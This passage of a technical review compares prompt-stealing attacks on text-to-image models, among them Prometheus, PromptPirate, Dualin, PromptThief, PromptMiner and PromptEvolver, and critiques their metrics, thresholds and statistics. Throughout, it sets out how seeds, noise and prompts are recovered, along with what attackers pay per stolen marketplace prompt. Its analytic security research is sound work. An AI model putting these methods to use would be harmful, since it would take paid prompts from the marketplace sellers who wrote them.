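That is up to 3,750 images per target, compared with 201 for Prometheus. It took about 62 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, on top of the 140 minutes for a full seed search.

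The comparison covered 100 images. To keep the recovered seed from inflating the scores, the team rendered both the original and the recovered prompt with five other seeds and compared the pairs. Each cell in the table gives two scores, the first when the method received the true subject and the second when it had to infer it. LPIPS is reported as a similarity, so higher is better for every score. Text similarity uses CLIP's text encoder.

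| Method | LPIPS similarity | CLIP similarity (images) | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptStealer | 0.47 / 0.37 | 0.80 / 0.71 | 0.77 / 0.61 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.40 / 0.37 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.58 / 0.42 |
| PH2P | 0.43 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.66 | 0.48 / 0.16 |
| PromptPirate | 0.52 / 0.40 | 0.83 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.51 |

PromptPirate leads in LPIPS similarity by 11% when the subject is given and by 8% when it is not. PromptStealer still scores higher on wording, perhaps because the test images come from the collection it was trained on. Each method attacked images from the version of Stable Diffusion it was designed for, which weakens the comparison because the scores reflect both the method's quality and the model's behaviour.

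When Mächtle and colleagues reran PromptPirate on 50 prompts with a wrong seed, the scores fell by an average of 5%. This suggests that an attacker without the right seed loses little accuracy, although they take it as proof that the right seed is essential. If the drop is relative, 0.52 becomes about 0.49, which is still above PromptStealer's 0.47. The search still worked with one wrong seed held fixed throughout, as the cancellation argument would predict.

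The proposed fix is to generate noise with ChaCha20, a cryptographic generator, and 256-bit seeds. Users could still reproduce an image from its seed, but nobody could try every seed. The change would not protect images already online. Drawing the noise would take about eight times as long, but that step accounts for at most 0.037% of the generation time. PyTorch's existing secure extension doesn't solve the problem, because one of its modes accepts no seed and the other keeps the 32-bit limit. Hugging Face acknowledged the report but planned no immediate change, and most of the other projects had not replied when the paper came out.

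### Recovering noise instead of a seed

A larger seed space would not stop an attacker who computes the noise from the picture, as Liu and colleagues do with Dualin, which recovers both prompt and noise.

To recover the prompt, a vision-language model is first instructed to describe the content of the target image but not its style. CLIP then picks the best-matching tags from a bank of terms for medium, style, lighting and quality. A language model combines the description and tags into a set of candidate prompts, and CLIP selects the one most similar to the image. Generating more candidates helps, up to about 30.

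Dualin computes the noise by running the DDIM step in reverse, as described in the first section, but with an empty prompt. The attacker can therefore edit the prompt later without computing the noise again. Liu and colleagues support this with a theorem that splits the generated image into the original, a reconstruction error and an offset due to the prompt. These terms add up to the generated image by definition, whatever their size, so the theorem doesn't show that the error is small.

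The experiments show a large gain in likeness. On DiffusionDB with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Dualin's images had a CLIP similarity of 0.928 to the targets. The best rival, VGD, which uses CLIP to guide a language model as it writes the prompt, scored 0.806. Results with two other generators were similar, and Dualin took about 19 seconds per image. The ablation shows where the gain came from, and its last column gives SSIM, a measure of structural likeness for which higher is better.

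| Version | CLIP similarity (images) | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and noise | 0.928 | 0.371 | 0.643 |
| Prompt only | 0.807 | 0.452 | 0.334 |
| Noise only | 0.739 | 0.263 | 0.680 |

With the prompt alone, Dualin is level with VGD. Nearly all of its lead is due to the noise. The noise alone even gives the best LPIPS and SSIM, so adding the prompt improves the meaning of the picture at some cost to its appearance. (Liu and colleagues' own discussion gives the CLIP similarity without the prompt as 0.263, but that is the LPIPS figure.)

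The method performs almost as well on photographs and other web images from COCO and LAION, which never had any starting noise. The noise it recovers is therefore better understood as an encoding of the picture in one particular model than as a record of how the picture was made. This encoding is useful for editing the picture but provides little information about the prompt.

Huang and colleagues extend the idea to an attacker who has no access to the victim model and need not know which one it was. They built a benchmark of 12,000 videos from three open generators. On an independent generator, even the original prompt and seed could produce a substantially different video, since a seed is only meaningful for the model it was used with. Their attack, V-PSA, captions the video and runs DDIM inversion on the attacker's own generator. It then adjusts the empty-prompt embedding in the guidance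 formula at every step to keep generation close to the inversion path. Similarity to the target rose from about 0.6 with prompts alone to about 0.9, though the recovered inputs work only on the generator they were computed for.

### Open and closed victims

| What the attacker recovers | What it takes | Closed victim model |
|---|---|---|
| The original seed | The victim's encoder and noise generator, and a small seed space | Generally impossible |
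| The original noise, approximately | The victim's encoder and denoising network | Generally impossible |
| Substitute noise for another model | The image, and full access to that other model | Possible, but of no use on the victim |

Seed recovery thus suits images from open models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, made with software that limits the range of seeds. Mächtle and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model. They defend this assumption by pointing out that a few models dominate in practice, with only seven appearing among the 50 most-liked uploads on CivitAI in August 2025.

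Midjourney and DALL·E publish neither their encoders nor their code for generating noise, so an attacker cannot convert a Midjourney picture into the latent grid that Midjourney used and has no candidate noise to compare it with. Without the weights, the attacker also cannot run PromptPirate's trials on the same model from the same starting noise. In Zhao and colleagues' market set, 15 of the 24 images came from Midjourney, DALL·E or Leonardo.ai. For such images, a search has to use noise that differs from the original, and the practical remedies are to hold one seed fixed or to average over several.

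## How well the attack works, and what the scores measure

Zhao and colleagues tested Prometheus on the two sets of images from the last section. The 50 prompts in DALLEPrompt cover styles such as oil painting and pixel art, formats such as film posters and early-1900s newspapers, and subjects from Darth Vader to a boombox. The 24 market images, which the paper calls RealPrompt, span eight styles and come from the marketplaces PromptBase and AIFrog. Their prompts average 32 words.

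The five baselines are plain BLIP captions, CLIP Interrogator, PromptStealer, PH2P and a description from GPT-4o. None of them generates an image and revises its prompt based on the result. PRISM does, but the comparison omits it, although Williams and colleagues had already tested it in 2024. The results can therefore show that Prometheus beats methods without this feedback, but not that it uses the feedback better than another search method would.

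### Results on the market images

The table gives the results for RealPrompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 as the proxy. As before, an attack succeeds if the recovered prompt has an SBERT similarity above 0.8 with the original.

| Method | CLIP similarity (images) | LPIPS | SBERT similarity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.758 | 0.761 | 0.710 | 16.7% |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.851 | 0.708 | 0.778 | 27.1% |
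| PromptStealer | 0.781 | 0.762 | 0.781 | 37.5% |
| PH2P | 0.793 | 0.795 | 0.611 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.854 | 0.685 | 0.774 | 33.3% |
| Prometheus | 0.901 | 0.625 | 0.799 | 62.5% |

Prometheus leads on every measure, as it does with the other two proxies and on all three versions of DALLEPrompt. The paper's abstract claims a 25.0% improvement in success rate, which is the percentage-point difference between Prometheus's 62.5% and PromptStealer's 37.5%. That is the largest lead over the best baseline in the six comparisons. The smallest is about 17 points, and the average is 21.5.

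The Mickey Mouse picture shows how the baselines can go wrong. Its original prompt has two mice and only two modifiers, "sculpture" and "hyperrealistic". PromptStealer returned "Mickey Mouse in a movie theater" with nine modifiers, including "8k", "cinematic" and "unreal engine 5". The recovered prompt leaves out one of the mice and doesn't suggest a sculpture.

GPT-4o's reluctance to name copyrighted characters explains little of its deficit. When Zhao and colleagues left out the images with such characters, its success rate with FLUX as the proxy rose only from 27.1% to 29.2%. They attribute the deficit to GPT-4o overfitting its training data. The format of its answers may matter too, because it wrote long descriptive sentences while sellers mostly write lists of phrases. The baseline would have been stronger if GPT-4o had been shown a few marketplace prompts as examples, or if a newer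 model had been used, since GPT-4o dates from 2024.

### A threshold close to the average

Prometheus and PromptStealer are 25 points apart in success, but their underlying scores are much closer. The average SBERT similarity is 0.799 for Prometheus and 0.781 for PromptStealer, a difference of 0.018. PromptStealer's lead over a plain BLIP caption is 0.071, about four times as large.

Both averages are close to the 0.8 threshold, so a small shift in scores moves many prompts across it. If PromptStealer's scores follow a normal distribution, a success rate of 37.5% implies a standard deviation of about 0.06. Raising every score by 0.018 would then increase the success rate to 49%, a gain of 12 points.

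The other 13 points come from the shape of the distribution. Prometheus's average is just below the 0.8 threshold, even though 15 of its 24 prompts score above it. The nine failures must therefore miss the threshold by more, on average, than the 15 successes clear it.

The average score and the success rate sometimes rank methods differently. On DALLEPrompt with FLUX, PromptStealer has a higher average than BLIP (0.733 against 0.721) but about half the success rate (13.3% against 24.7%). Prometheus's success rate on the market images rises from 54.2% with ShuttleDiffusion to 62.5% with Stable Diffusion 3.5, while its average rises by only 0.001.

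Zhao and colleagues take the 0.8 threshold from three papers on adversarial text, where researchers change a passage slightly to fool a classifier and use a similarity score to check that a reader would still understand it the same way. Such edits keep most of the words. A recovered prompt is a new text with its own length and order, so there is no particular reason why 0.8 should separate success from failure in prompt recovery. Success rates at several thresholds, or a plot of all 24 scores, would have been more informative.

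### Six more prompts out of 24

Prometheus succeeded on 15 of 24 prompts (62.5%) and PromptStealer on 9 (37.5%). With so few images, the 95% confidence intervals are wide. By Wilson's method, Prometheus's runs from about 43% to 79% and PromptStealer's from about 21% to 57%, so the two overlap.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume 24 independent images. A seller who offers a style usually keeps most of the wording and changes the subject, so an attack that recovers the modifiers from one image in a style will probably recover them from the other two. If the attack always succeeded on all three images in a style or failed on all three, the test would have only eight independent cases, and the interval for Prometheus would run from about 31% to 86%. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment three times, which averages out the attack's randomness but adds no new prompts.

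Both methods attacked the same images, so comparing their separate intervals is a crude test. It matters more how many images each method succeeded on when the other failed. If PromptStealer never succeeded where Prometheus failed, Prometheus's six extra successes would be unlikely to come from chance (p = 0.03 in a sign test). If PromptStealer had even one such success, against seven for Prometheus, the p-value would be 0.07. The published tables give only totals, so a reader cannot tell which of these happened.

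Prometheus won all six comparisons on all four measures, including those on the 50 prompts of DALLEPrompt, and this is the better evidence that it is ahead. The six comparisons are not independent, since each set of prompts is used in three of them. The ranking is still unlikely to be due to luck, though the size of the lead is much less certain.

### Why PH2P scores zero

PH2P had a success rate of 0% with every proxy on both test sets. Yet on the market images, its pictures were closer to the targets than PromptStealer's by CLIP similarity with two of the three proxies, scoring 0.815 against 0.770 with ShuttleDiffusion and 0.793 against 0.781 with Stable Diffusion 3.5. By LPIPS, they were closer only with ShuttleDiffusion.

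PH2P's prompt for the Mickey Mouse picture began with "minion minion bunny dnd" and ended with "amas expectations monument". A string like this cannot come close in meaning to a seller's sentence, whatever picture it produces. PH2P's loss does not reward readable text, so a success rate based on SBERT scores the method on something it was not optimized for.

The zero is a fair measure of whether PH2P recovered the seller's words, and Zhao and colleagues do set out to recover readable prompts. But it doesn't measure how closely the images match. On that measure, PH2P does much worse on DALLEPrompt than on the other test set, with CLIP similarities between 0.49 and 0.66, below plain BLIP captions with every proxy. The difference is hard to explain, because the method and the proxies are the same in both tests.

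### The same style with a new subject

Zhao and colleagues tested reusability by having GPT-4o replace the central subject of each recovered prompt and keep the rest unchanged. RealPrompt suits this test because it has three subjects per style. The scores below presumably compare the new prompt and image with the seller's prompt and image for the new subject.

| Method | SBERT similarity | Success rate | CLIP similarity (images) | LPIPS |
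|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.749 | 29.2% | 0.755 | 0.765 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.779 | 22.9% | 0.785 | 0.725 |
| PromptStealer | 0.809 | 54.2% | 0.775 | 0.756 |
| PH2P | 0.627 | 0% | 0.730 | 0.748 |
| GPT-4o | 0.801 | 47.9% | 0.767 | 0.715 |
| Prometheus | 0.835 | 70.8% | 0.832 | 0.681 |

Most success rates are higher here than in the first test, even though the task is harder, because GPT-4o replaces the old subject with the correct new one. This gives every method part of the answer and removes any mistake the method made about the old subject. Even BLIP, which rarely mentions style, rises from 16.7% to 29.2%. The text scores in this test are therefore a weak measure of what an attack recovered.

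The image scores are more useful in this test because the targets are pictures that Prometheus never saw during the search. In the first test, the scores used the same measures that had guided the search, on the same target images. Prometheus leads the best baseline in CLIP similarity by 0.047, the same margin as in the first test with Stable Diffusion 3.5. This is good evidence that the search found more than the incidental details of one picture. It also counts against the blanket claim in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Prompt Template Stealing for Text-to-Image Models* that single-image methods produce prompts too closely tied to their target image to generalise.

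The test cannot separate style from content. CLIP similarity mostly reflects content, so some of Prometheus's lead may come from recovering a setting that the three images share, such as the concert hall, rather than the style.

### Three images in one style

An attacker, like any buyer, can often see several images in the same style on a marketplace. Zhao and colleagues simulated this by recovering a prompt from each of the three images and asking GPT-4o to summarise the three prompts in one sentence with the desired subject. Prometheus's success rate rose to 79.2%, but the best baseline reached 75.0%, a difference of one image out of 24.

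The paper attributes the smaller gap to the baselines' ability to combine information from several images, so that one prompt makes up for what another missed. An attacker with three images might therefore get nearly the same success rate from a method that needs less computation, if they accept the threshold of 0.8 as the measure of success.

Merging helped Prometheus itself less than Zhao and colleagues suggest. They report a rise in SBERT similarity from 0.814 to 0.840, but the first figure comes from the test without a change of subject. The proper comparison is with the single-image reuse test, where the attack also received the new subject. Compared with that test, SBERT similarity rose from 0.835 to 0.840 and CLIP similarity from 0.832 to 0.834, while LPIPS distance got slightly worse, from 0.681 to 0.684. The success rate still rose by more than eight percentage points because the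 threshold again magnified a tiny change.

### What people thought of the pictures

Zhao and colleagues also asked 103 volunteers to rate, on a five-level scale, how similar the regenerated images looked to the targets. Each volunteer saw twelve groups of images, each with a target and six regenerated versions, one from Prometheus and one from each baseline. This produced 7,416 ratings in all. The questionnaire hid the names of the methods and shuffled their order, and the volunteers did not know that the study was about stealing prompts. Prometheus received the highest ratings.

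About 87% of the volunteers were between 18 and 30, and 65% had a postgraduate degree, which probably matters little for judging whether two pictures look alike. The study is valuable because the search could not optimise for human ratings directly. But volunteers were asked only how similar the images were, so each had to decide how much weight to give the subject, layout and style. Their ratings also provide no information about the wording of the prompts or about reuse.

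### A likeness, a text or a style

CLIP similarity, LPIPS and the user study show whether an attack can reproduce an image, while SBERT similarity and the success rate show whether it recovered the meaning of the seller's prompt. The subject-swap test comes closest to showing whether the attack obtained a style the attacker can reuse.

An attack can do one of these well without the others. Li and colleagues report a CLIP similarity of up to 0.958 and an SBERT similarity of up to 0.751 for their attack, PromptMiner, though the two figures may come from different experiments. An attack with both scores would reproduce pictures almost perfectly, but its average prompt would fail the 0.8 test. Li and colleagues would still count it as a success, because their definition accepts any prompt that leads to highly similar images.

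Buyers pay mainly for the style. Reproducing the image is the least useful result for a thief, who already has it. Recovering the exact words is not much more useful by itself, because some synonyms would work equally well. Yet the headline success rate in the Prometheus abstract measures word recovery, and the paper has no measure of style alone.

### A measure of style, and one of significance

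*The Prompt Stealing Fallacy* (USENIX Security Symposium, August 2026) tries to fill this gap. It first rejects an older score, the CLIP similarity between a stolen prompt and the image generated from that same prompt. On images from Lexica, this score barely correlated, or even correlated negatively, with how well attacks recovered the wording or the picture.

The paper attributes this to CLIP capturing style poorly. A simpler explanation is that the score doesn't use the original prompt or the target image, so a prompt for a completely different picture would score well as long as the generator followed it. Zhao and colleagues do not use this score, so the criticism does not affect their results.

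The first replacement, Style Similarity, is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the target image and the regenerated image in a model called Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD). CSD is trained on pictures altered to obscure their content but keep their colours, textures and artistic manner, so two pictures in the same style should have similar embeddings even if they show different things.

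The second, Prompt Significance, combines the text with the image:

PS = STS · (S_stolen − S_unrelated) / (S_rerun − S_unrelated)

PS is STS × (S_stolen − S_unrelated) / (S_rerun − S_unrelated). STS is the similarity between the original and stolen prompts, measured with CLIP's text encoder. Each S is a CLIP similarity to the target image: S_stolen is for the image generated from the stolen prompt, S_unrelated is the average for unrelated images, and S_rerun is for a new image generated from the original prompt. For example, if STS is 0.6, S_stolen is 0.75, S_unrelated is 0.5 and S_rerun is 0.9, then PS is 0.6 × (0.25 / 0.40) = 0.375.

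The fraction improves on raw CLIP similarity. An irrelevant picture scores 0, and a picture as close to the target as one generated from the original prompt with a new seed scores 1. The evaluation of Prometheus lacks this reference level.

Multiplying by STS is harder to defend. *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy* describes the score as a measure of how much a phrase contributes to the image, but the formula multiplies two overall similarities and has no term for individual phrases. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the attack failed on the words or on the picture. The problem with PH2P also recurs, because an unreadable prompt scores near zero however good its image is.

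### Eight attacks, tested again

*The Prompt Stealing Fallacy* applies these measures to eight existing methods. Six are PEZ, PH2P, BLIP, CLIP Interrogator, PromptStealer and GPT-4o. The other two are Textual Inversion, which fits a soft prompt (a free embedding vector) to the image, and DI-FT, which fine-tunes a model to write prompts that share as many word sequences as possible with the originals. The paper does not test or cite Prometheus.

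The main test used 1,000 prompts and images from Lexica, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the generator.

| Method | CLIP similarity (images) | Text similarity (STS) | Style Similarity | Prompt Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| PH2P | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Textual Inversion | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| BLIP | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
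| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| PromptStealer | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| DI-FT | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

PromptStealer recovers the wording far better than CLIP Interrogator (0.69 against 0.50), but the images made from its prompts are no closer to the targets in content or style. The same is true of DI-FT. *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy* concludes that most of the extra words these attacks recover have little effect on the image, and that the attacks are less effective than their papers reported. It also finds that PromptStealer recovers only 9.88% of modifiers.

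Zhao and colleagues' results show the same pattern, though they don't comment on it. On the market images with Stable Diffusion 3.5, PromptStealer had the highest SBERT similarity of the five baselines but the second-lowest CLIP similarity between images. Results from two teams using different prompts and generators thus show that PromptStealer, the first dedicated attack, beats general-purpose tools on prompt similarity but not on image similarity.

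The conclusion about low-value words is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy* defines a phrase's contribution as how much the image changes when it is regenerated without that phrase in the original prompt. However, its comparison of the eight methods does not count how many high-contribution phrases each one recovered. PromptStealer's training on Lexica may also raise its wording score, as in the PromptPirate tests.

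A second test used only ten prompts, taken from PromptBase and PromptHero. With DALL·E 3 as the victim model, PromptStealer again scored higher than CLIP Interrogator on wording (0.63 against 0.56) but lower on image similarity (0.77 against 0.81) and style (0.51 against 0.53). Ten prompts can hardly establish this pattern on their own, but the results agree with the larger test.

Textual Inversion is the only existing method with a significantly higher Style Similarity than the best general-purpose tool. It takes 18 minutes per image, which costs about 54 cents on a graphics card rented at 1.79 dollars an hour, the rate used in *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy*. The paper dismisses the method as too expensive, at more than 2,000 queries and 12 dollars per image, but that price assumes a fee for every query. Midjourney charges this way, but Textual Inversion cannot run there because it needs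 the model's weights. A more serious drawback for a prompt thief is that the method returns a soft prompt instead of text.

The Prometheus paper's reuse test, which grades wording, also ranks the tools differently from Zhao and colleagues' test, which grades style. In the Prometheus paper, PromptStealer had the highest reuse success rate of the baselines, and CLIP Interrogator did worse than a plain caption. Zhao and colleagues replaced the subject with a young wife, a young husband or an elderly man and measured Style Similarity. PromptStealer's score fell from 0.46 to between 0.22 and 0.27, while CLIP Interrogator's fell only from 0.50 to between 0.41 and 0.43.

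### Whether the criticism applies to Prometheus

*The Prompt Stealing Fallacy* attributes the weak results of black-box methods, which work without the generator's weights, to lost information. These methods compress the image into an embedding, which loses fine detail, and then turn the embedding into text, which adds ambiguity. They never use the generator, so they can't correct these errors. PromptStealer and DI-FT also train on real prompts, but this teaches them to imitate the wording of prompts rather than to produce the right image.

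Part of this criticism applies to Prometheus, which depends on BLIP for captions and CLIP for ranking. But Prometheus tests phrases on generated images during its search, so the criticism that the process is cut off from image generation does not apply. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it also beats the baselines on both images and words.

*The Prompt Stealing Fallacy* has some evidence on whether feedback from a proxy is as good as feedback from the victim model. Its attack, PromptThief, normally tests candidate phrases on the victim model itself. The table shows the results when DALL·E 3 was the victim but the feedback came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, with CLIP Interrogator for comparison.

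| Method | CLIP similarity (images) | Text similarity (STS) | Style Similarity | Prompt Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptThief, feedback from DALL·E 3 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| PromptThief, feedback from Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| CLIP Interrogator, no feedback | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

When the feedback came from a model other than the victim, PromptThief did slightly worse than CLIP Interrogator on all four measures. The paper calls this reasonable transfer, which overstates the result. Feedback from a proxy can give an attacker no advantage if the proxy is too different from the victim.

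This result raises a concern about Prometheus but does not refute it. The test appears to use the same ten market prompts as before, and Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, is much weaker than DALL·E 3. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the proxies Zhao and colleagues use, are far closer to commercial models in quality. But if they rendered their recovered prompts on the proxy, as they probably did, their image scores would not reflect such a loss.

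An attacker could avoid the problem by paying for feedback from the victim. *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy* estimates that a Midjourney image costs 0.6 cents if the attacker uses a 30-dollar monthly plan around the clock. At that rate, the 201 images of a Prometheus run would cost about 1.21 dollars, less than the paper's average prompt price of 3.99 dollars. If the attacker used only the plan's 900 fast images, the run would cost 6.70 dollars, more than buying the prompt.

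Neither paper reports a Style Similarity for Prometheus. Computing one would not require rerunning the attack, because CSD needs only the 24 target images and the pictures Zhao and colleagues already generated from the recovered prompts.

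## Other ways to search with feedback

A prompt search needs a source of candidates, a rule for accepting them, and a score for the rule to use. Prometheus takes its candidates from captions and a fixed list, accepts a phrase if it improves the match by a set amount, and computes the score on an image from a local proxy model. Its greedy search only appends phrases, so a wrong word in the starting caption stays in the prompt. Several newer methods avoid this by having a model write or rewrite the whole prompt.

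### Two uses of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs with a number called the reward and adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. PromptMiner, the attack by Li and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to tune the captioning model BLIP to one target image. BLIP's own weights stay fixed, but a small added network, the adapter, changes BLIP's internal state just before it picks each token.

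The adapter first learns to imitate ten ordinary BLIP captions of the target. It then writes its own complete prompts, and the victim model generates an image from each. The reward is the CLIP similarity between that image and the target.

A single reward for a whole prompt gives little indication of which tokens helped, so Li and colleagues add a reward after every token. Let Φ be ten times the CLIP similarity between the unfinished prompt and the target image. The reward for adding a token is:

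γ · Φ(prompt with the token) − Φ(prompt without it)

Here γ = 0.98 discounts later rewards, and the last step subtracts Φ once more. Over a prompt of T tokens, the intermediate terms cancel:

total reward = γᵀ · CLIP(generated image, target image) − Φ(empty prompt)

The last term is the same for every prompt, so the match between text and image helps the adapter learn early on, but raising that match alone can't increase a prompt's total reward. This avoids the main weakness of PEZ, which optimises only that match. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the adapter reached high image similarity in far fewer steps with the extra rewards than without them.

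The factor γᵀ also gives shorter prompts a higher reward for the same similarity. It is about 0.82 for ten tokens and 0.55 for thirty, so the longer prompt would need a similarity about 50% higher to get the same reward. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of modifiers in these prompts to BLIP's training data, which contained few of them, but the discount probably contributes. PromptMiner therefore uses this phase only to recover the subject and searches for modifiers separately.

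PromptThief, the attack in *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy*, uses reinforcement learning before the attacker has chosen a target. It starts from LLaVA-1.5, an openly available vision-language model, and first fine-tunes it to write the original prompt for each image in the Lexica collection. The model then writes a group of prompts for each training image and receives this reward for each:

reward = 0.5 · STS + 0.5 · J

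STS is the text similarity from the last section, measured here between the written prompt and the original. J, the Jaccard score, is the number of tokens the two prompts share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both. Training raises the probability of prompts that score above their group's average, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

The reward requires the training images' original prompts, which the attacker has because Lexica published them. The attacker doesn't need the prompt behind the target image. According to the paper's abstract, style similarity also guides the reinforcement learning, but the reward formula has no style term. PromptThief uses Style Similarity only later, when it tests candidates on generated images.

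PromptThief's training took about 200 hours on an A100 graphics card, which *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy* prices at 357 dollars. Each attack then costs about 27 cents. At the paper's average prompt price of 3.99 dollars, the attacker would have to steal about 96 prompts before the training and attacks together cost less than buying the prompts.

### What survives to the next round

PromptMiner's second phase adapts fuzzing, a way of testing software by repeatedly altering inputs and keeping the useful ones for further changes. It keeps a pool of the five best prompts so far and repeats four steps:

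1. Choose a prompt from the pool, balancing high scores against prompts that it has seldom tried.
2. Have a small vision-language model look at the target and edit the prompt. The edit may rephrase the subject, add a visible detail, or write or revise the description and style.
3. Generate an image and measure its CLIP similarity to the target.
4. Add the new prompt to the pool and drop the lowest-scoring one if there are more than five.

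The phase uses 100 queries, on top of about 100 for the reinforcement learning. For prompts with modifiers, the first 30 edits change only the subject. Because a prompt can stay in the pool without being the best, the search may find two phrases that help only when used together. The greedy search in Prometheus would reject the first phrase and never test the pair.

Rewriting can also correct the caption. For one photograph, BLIP described a man reading a newspaper with "a glass of beer", while the original text mentions only "a drink". PromptMiner replaced the beer with coffee, which is also a guess, and returned "a man wearing glasses sitting at a table, drinking coffee, reading the newspaper". Prometheus could have added coffee to the caption, but it could not have removed the beer.

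PromptThief's search is closer to Prometheus's. Its trained model writes ten prompts for the target, giving ten possible subjects and a pool of modifiers. PromptThief generates an image for each subject on the victim model and keeps the subject whose image has the highest Style Similarity to the target. It accepts any modifier that appears in more than half of the ten prompts, without testing it. It then adds the others greedily, most frequent first, judging each by Style Similarity, until the prompt has 77 tokens. The search takes 30 to 67 queries and 3.6 minutes on average.

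Ranking modifiers by frequency is a reasonable replacement for CLIP's ranking, because the model should repeat the phrases it assigns the highest probability. It may also repeat phrases just because they are common on Lexica. Choosing the subject by Style Similarity is harder to justify because the measure is meant to ignore content. A wrong subject could be chosen if its image had the right colours and textures.

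PromptEvolver, by Buchnick and colleagues, uses a genetic algorithm, as PromptPirate does. PromptPirate joins lists of modifiers at random points, but PromptEvolver has a vision-language model combine whole prompts while looking at the target. The model, Qwen3-VL, first writes ten different prompts of about 50 words. Each of five generations then produces ten more:

1. Draw two prompts at random and take the higher-scoring one as a parent, then do the same for a second parent.
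2. Have the model combine the parents, keeping what they agree on and checking the target image where they differ.
3. With a probability of 10%, have the model make one to three further corrections.
4. Generate three images from the new prompt and average their similarity to the target.
5. Keep the ten best of the twenty old and new prompts.

This comes to 60 prompts and 180 images per target, and a run took just over six minutes. Averaging over three images reduces the chance that a poor prompt survives because of a lucky seed. But PromptEvolver scores each prompt only once, so a prompt with three lucky images keeps its advantage for the rest of the run.

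The method works with any similarity measure, and an attacker could run it on a closed victim model or a local proxy. On a paid service, its 180 images would cost about as much as PromptMiner's 200 or so, and roughly three to six times as much as PromptThief's 30 to 67.

### Evidence without a generated image

PROVE, the method by Mallick and colleagues, builds the prompt without generating any images. It is a useful comparison because it shows how well an attacker can recover a prompt with careful description alone.

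PROVE takes its evidence from the target image itself. It uses CLIP to check short claims about each object against a crop, and takes counts and positions from an object detector. A claim passes if it scores no more than 0.03 below the object's bare label. PROVE then joins the passing claims into a prompt by fixed rules. It requires no training and no access to the victim model.

Mallick and colleagues overstate what their algorithm does when they describe every claim in the prompt as grounded in evidence. The algorithm puts the overall caption of the image into the prompt without checking it, and an error by the detector becomes a false count. One recovered prompt for an image of a bedroom includes both "a ceiling fan with lights" and "two fans". The CLIP test also lets through empty phrases, such as "no specific shape, no condition details" at the end of a prompt for a photograph of a dog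 in shallow water.

PROVE also deliberately leaves out the names of artists and platforms. This is sensible for a tool that people might use on copyrighted pictures, but it limits PROVE as an attack on marketplace prompts, where artists' names are among the most common modifiers.

### The case for simply asking

Buchnick and colleagues report that giving a strong vision-language model a plain instruction can match or beat more complex prompt optimisation. If the attacker can get an equally good prompt by asking the model for one, the search may not be worth running.

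Their baseline has Qwen3-VL write 60 prompts, generates three images from each, and keeps the prompt whose images score highest. It uses as many trial images as PromptEvolver and nearly as many as Prometheus. It leaves out only the building of new prompts from earlier successes.

The test used 100 images each from Lexica, COCO, Flickr8K, LAION and CelebA (celebrity portraits). The baseline beat PEZ, CLIP Interrogator and two other methods on all five collections by two of the image measures, BLIP similarity and DreamSim, which combines several image networks to approximate human judgements of likeness. Results on CLIP similarity were mixed, with the baseline scoring below CLIP Interrogator on Lexica (0.77 against 0.79) and CelebA (0.64 against 0.68).

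The comparison also mixes the effects of the prompts with those of the generator. Buchnick and colleagues note that the earlier methods were built for other text-to-image models, while their baseline used the recent FLUX.2-klein. The baseline still matched or beat CLIP Interrogator when they switched it to the older SDXL-Turbo, so the newer generator probably doesn't explain the whole result.

Mallick and colleagues provide better evidence, but only for one comparison. They asked a vision-language model to describe each image and compared the result with PromptMiner and PROVE on the same 100 images per collection. The table gives the DINO similarity between the target and the image generated from the recovered prompt, a score that none of these methods optimises.

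| Images and generator | Vision-language model, asked once | PromptMiner | PROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, FLUX.1-dev | 0.578 | 0.518 | 0.660 |
| COCO, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.597 | 0.533 | 0.615 |
| Flickr30K, FLUX.1-dev | 0.573 | 0.518 | 0.610 |
| Flickr30K, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.587 | 0.490 | 0.593 |
| Lexica, FLUX.1-dev | 0.621 | 0.742 | 0.741 |
| Lexica, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.627 | 0.596 | 0.611 |

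The single description beat PromptMiner in five of the six rows, although PromptMiner generates about 200 images per target. This result seriously challenges the case for searching with generated images. The single description also beat PROVE in the last row, where PROVE did not lead on any of the paper's three measures.

Li and colleagues found the opposite in their own tests. On Lexica prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PromptMiner had a CLIP similarity of 0.921 to the target, compared with 0.857 for a description by GPT-4o. It also did better on LPIPS (0.407 against 0.441), a metric it does not optimise.

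The two teams used different images and measures, and each tested its own method against a rival's, so neither result is conclusive. The kind of image also matters. Four of the six rows in the table use real photographs, which have no original prompt and few style phrases to recover. PromptMiner clearly beat the description only on Lexica, whose prompts are closest to those on marketplaces.

### What building on earlier results adds

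PromptEvolver and its baseline use the same vision-language model, the same generator and the same number of images. The evaluation of Prometheus lacks a control in which the attacker picks the best of many independent prompts, and comparing PromptEvolver with its baseline comes close to that control. The table shows CLIP similarity for the baseline first, then for PromptEvolver when it used CLIP to guide the search.

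| Setting | Lexica | COCO | CelebA | Flickr8K | LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
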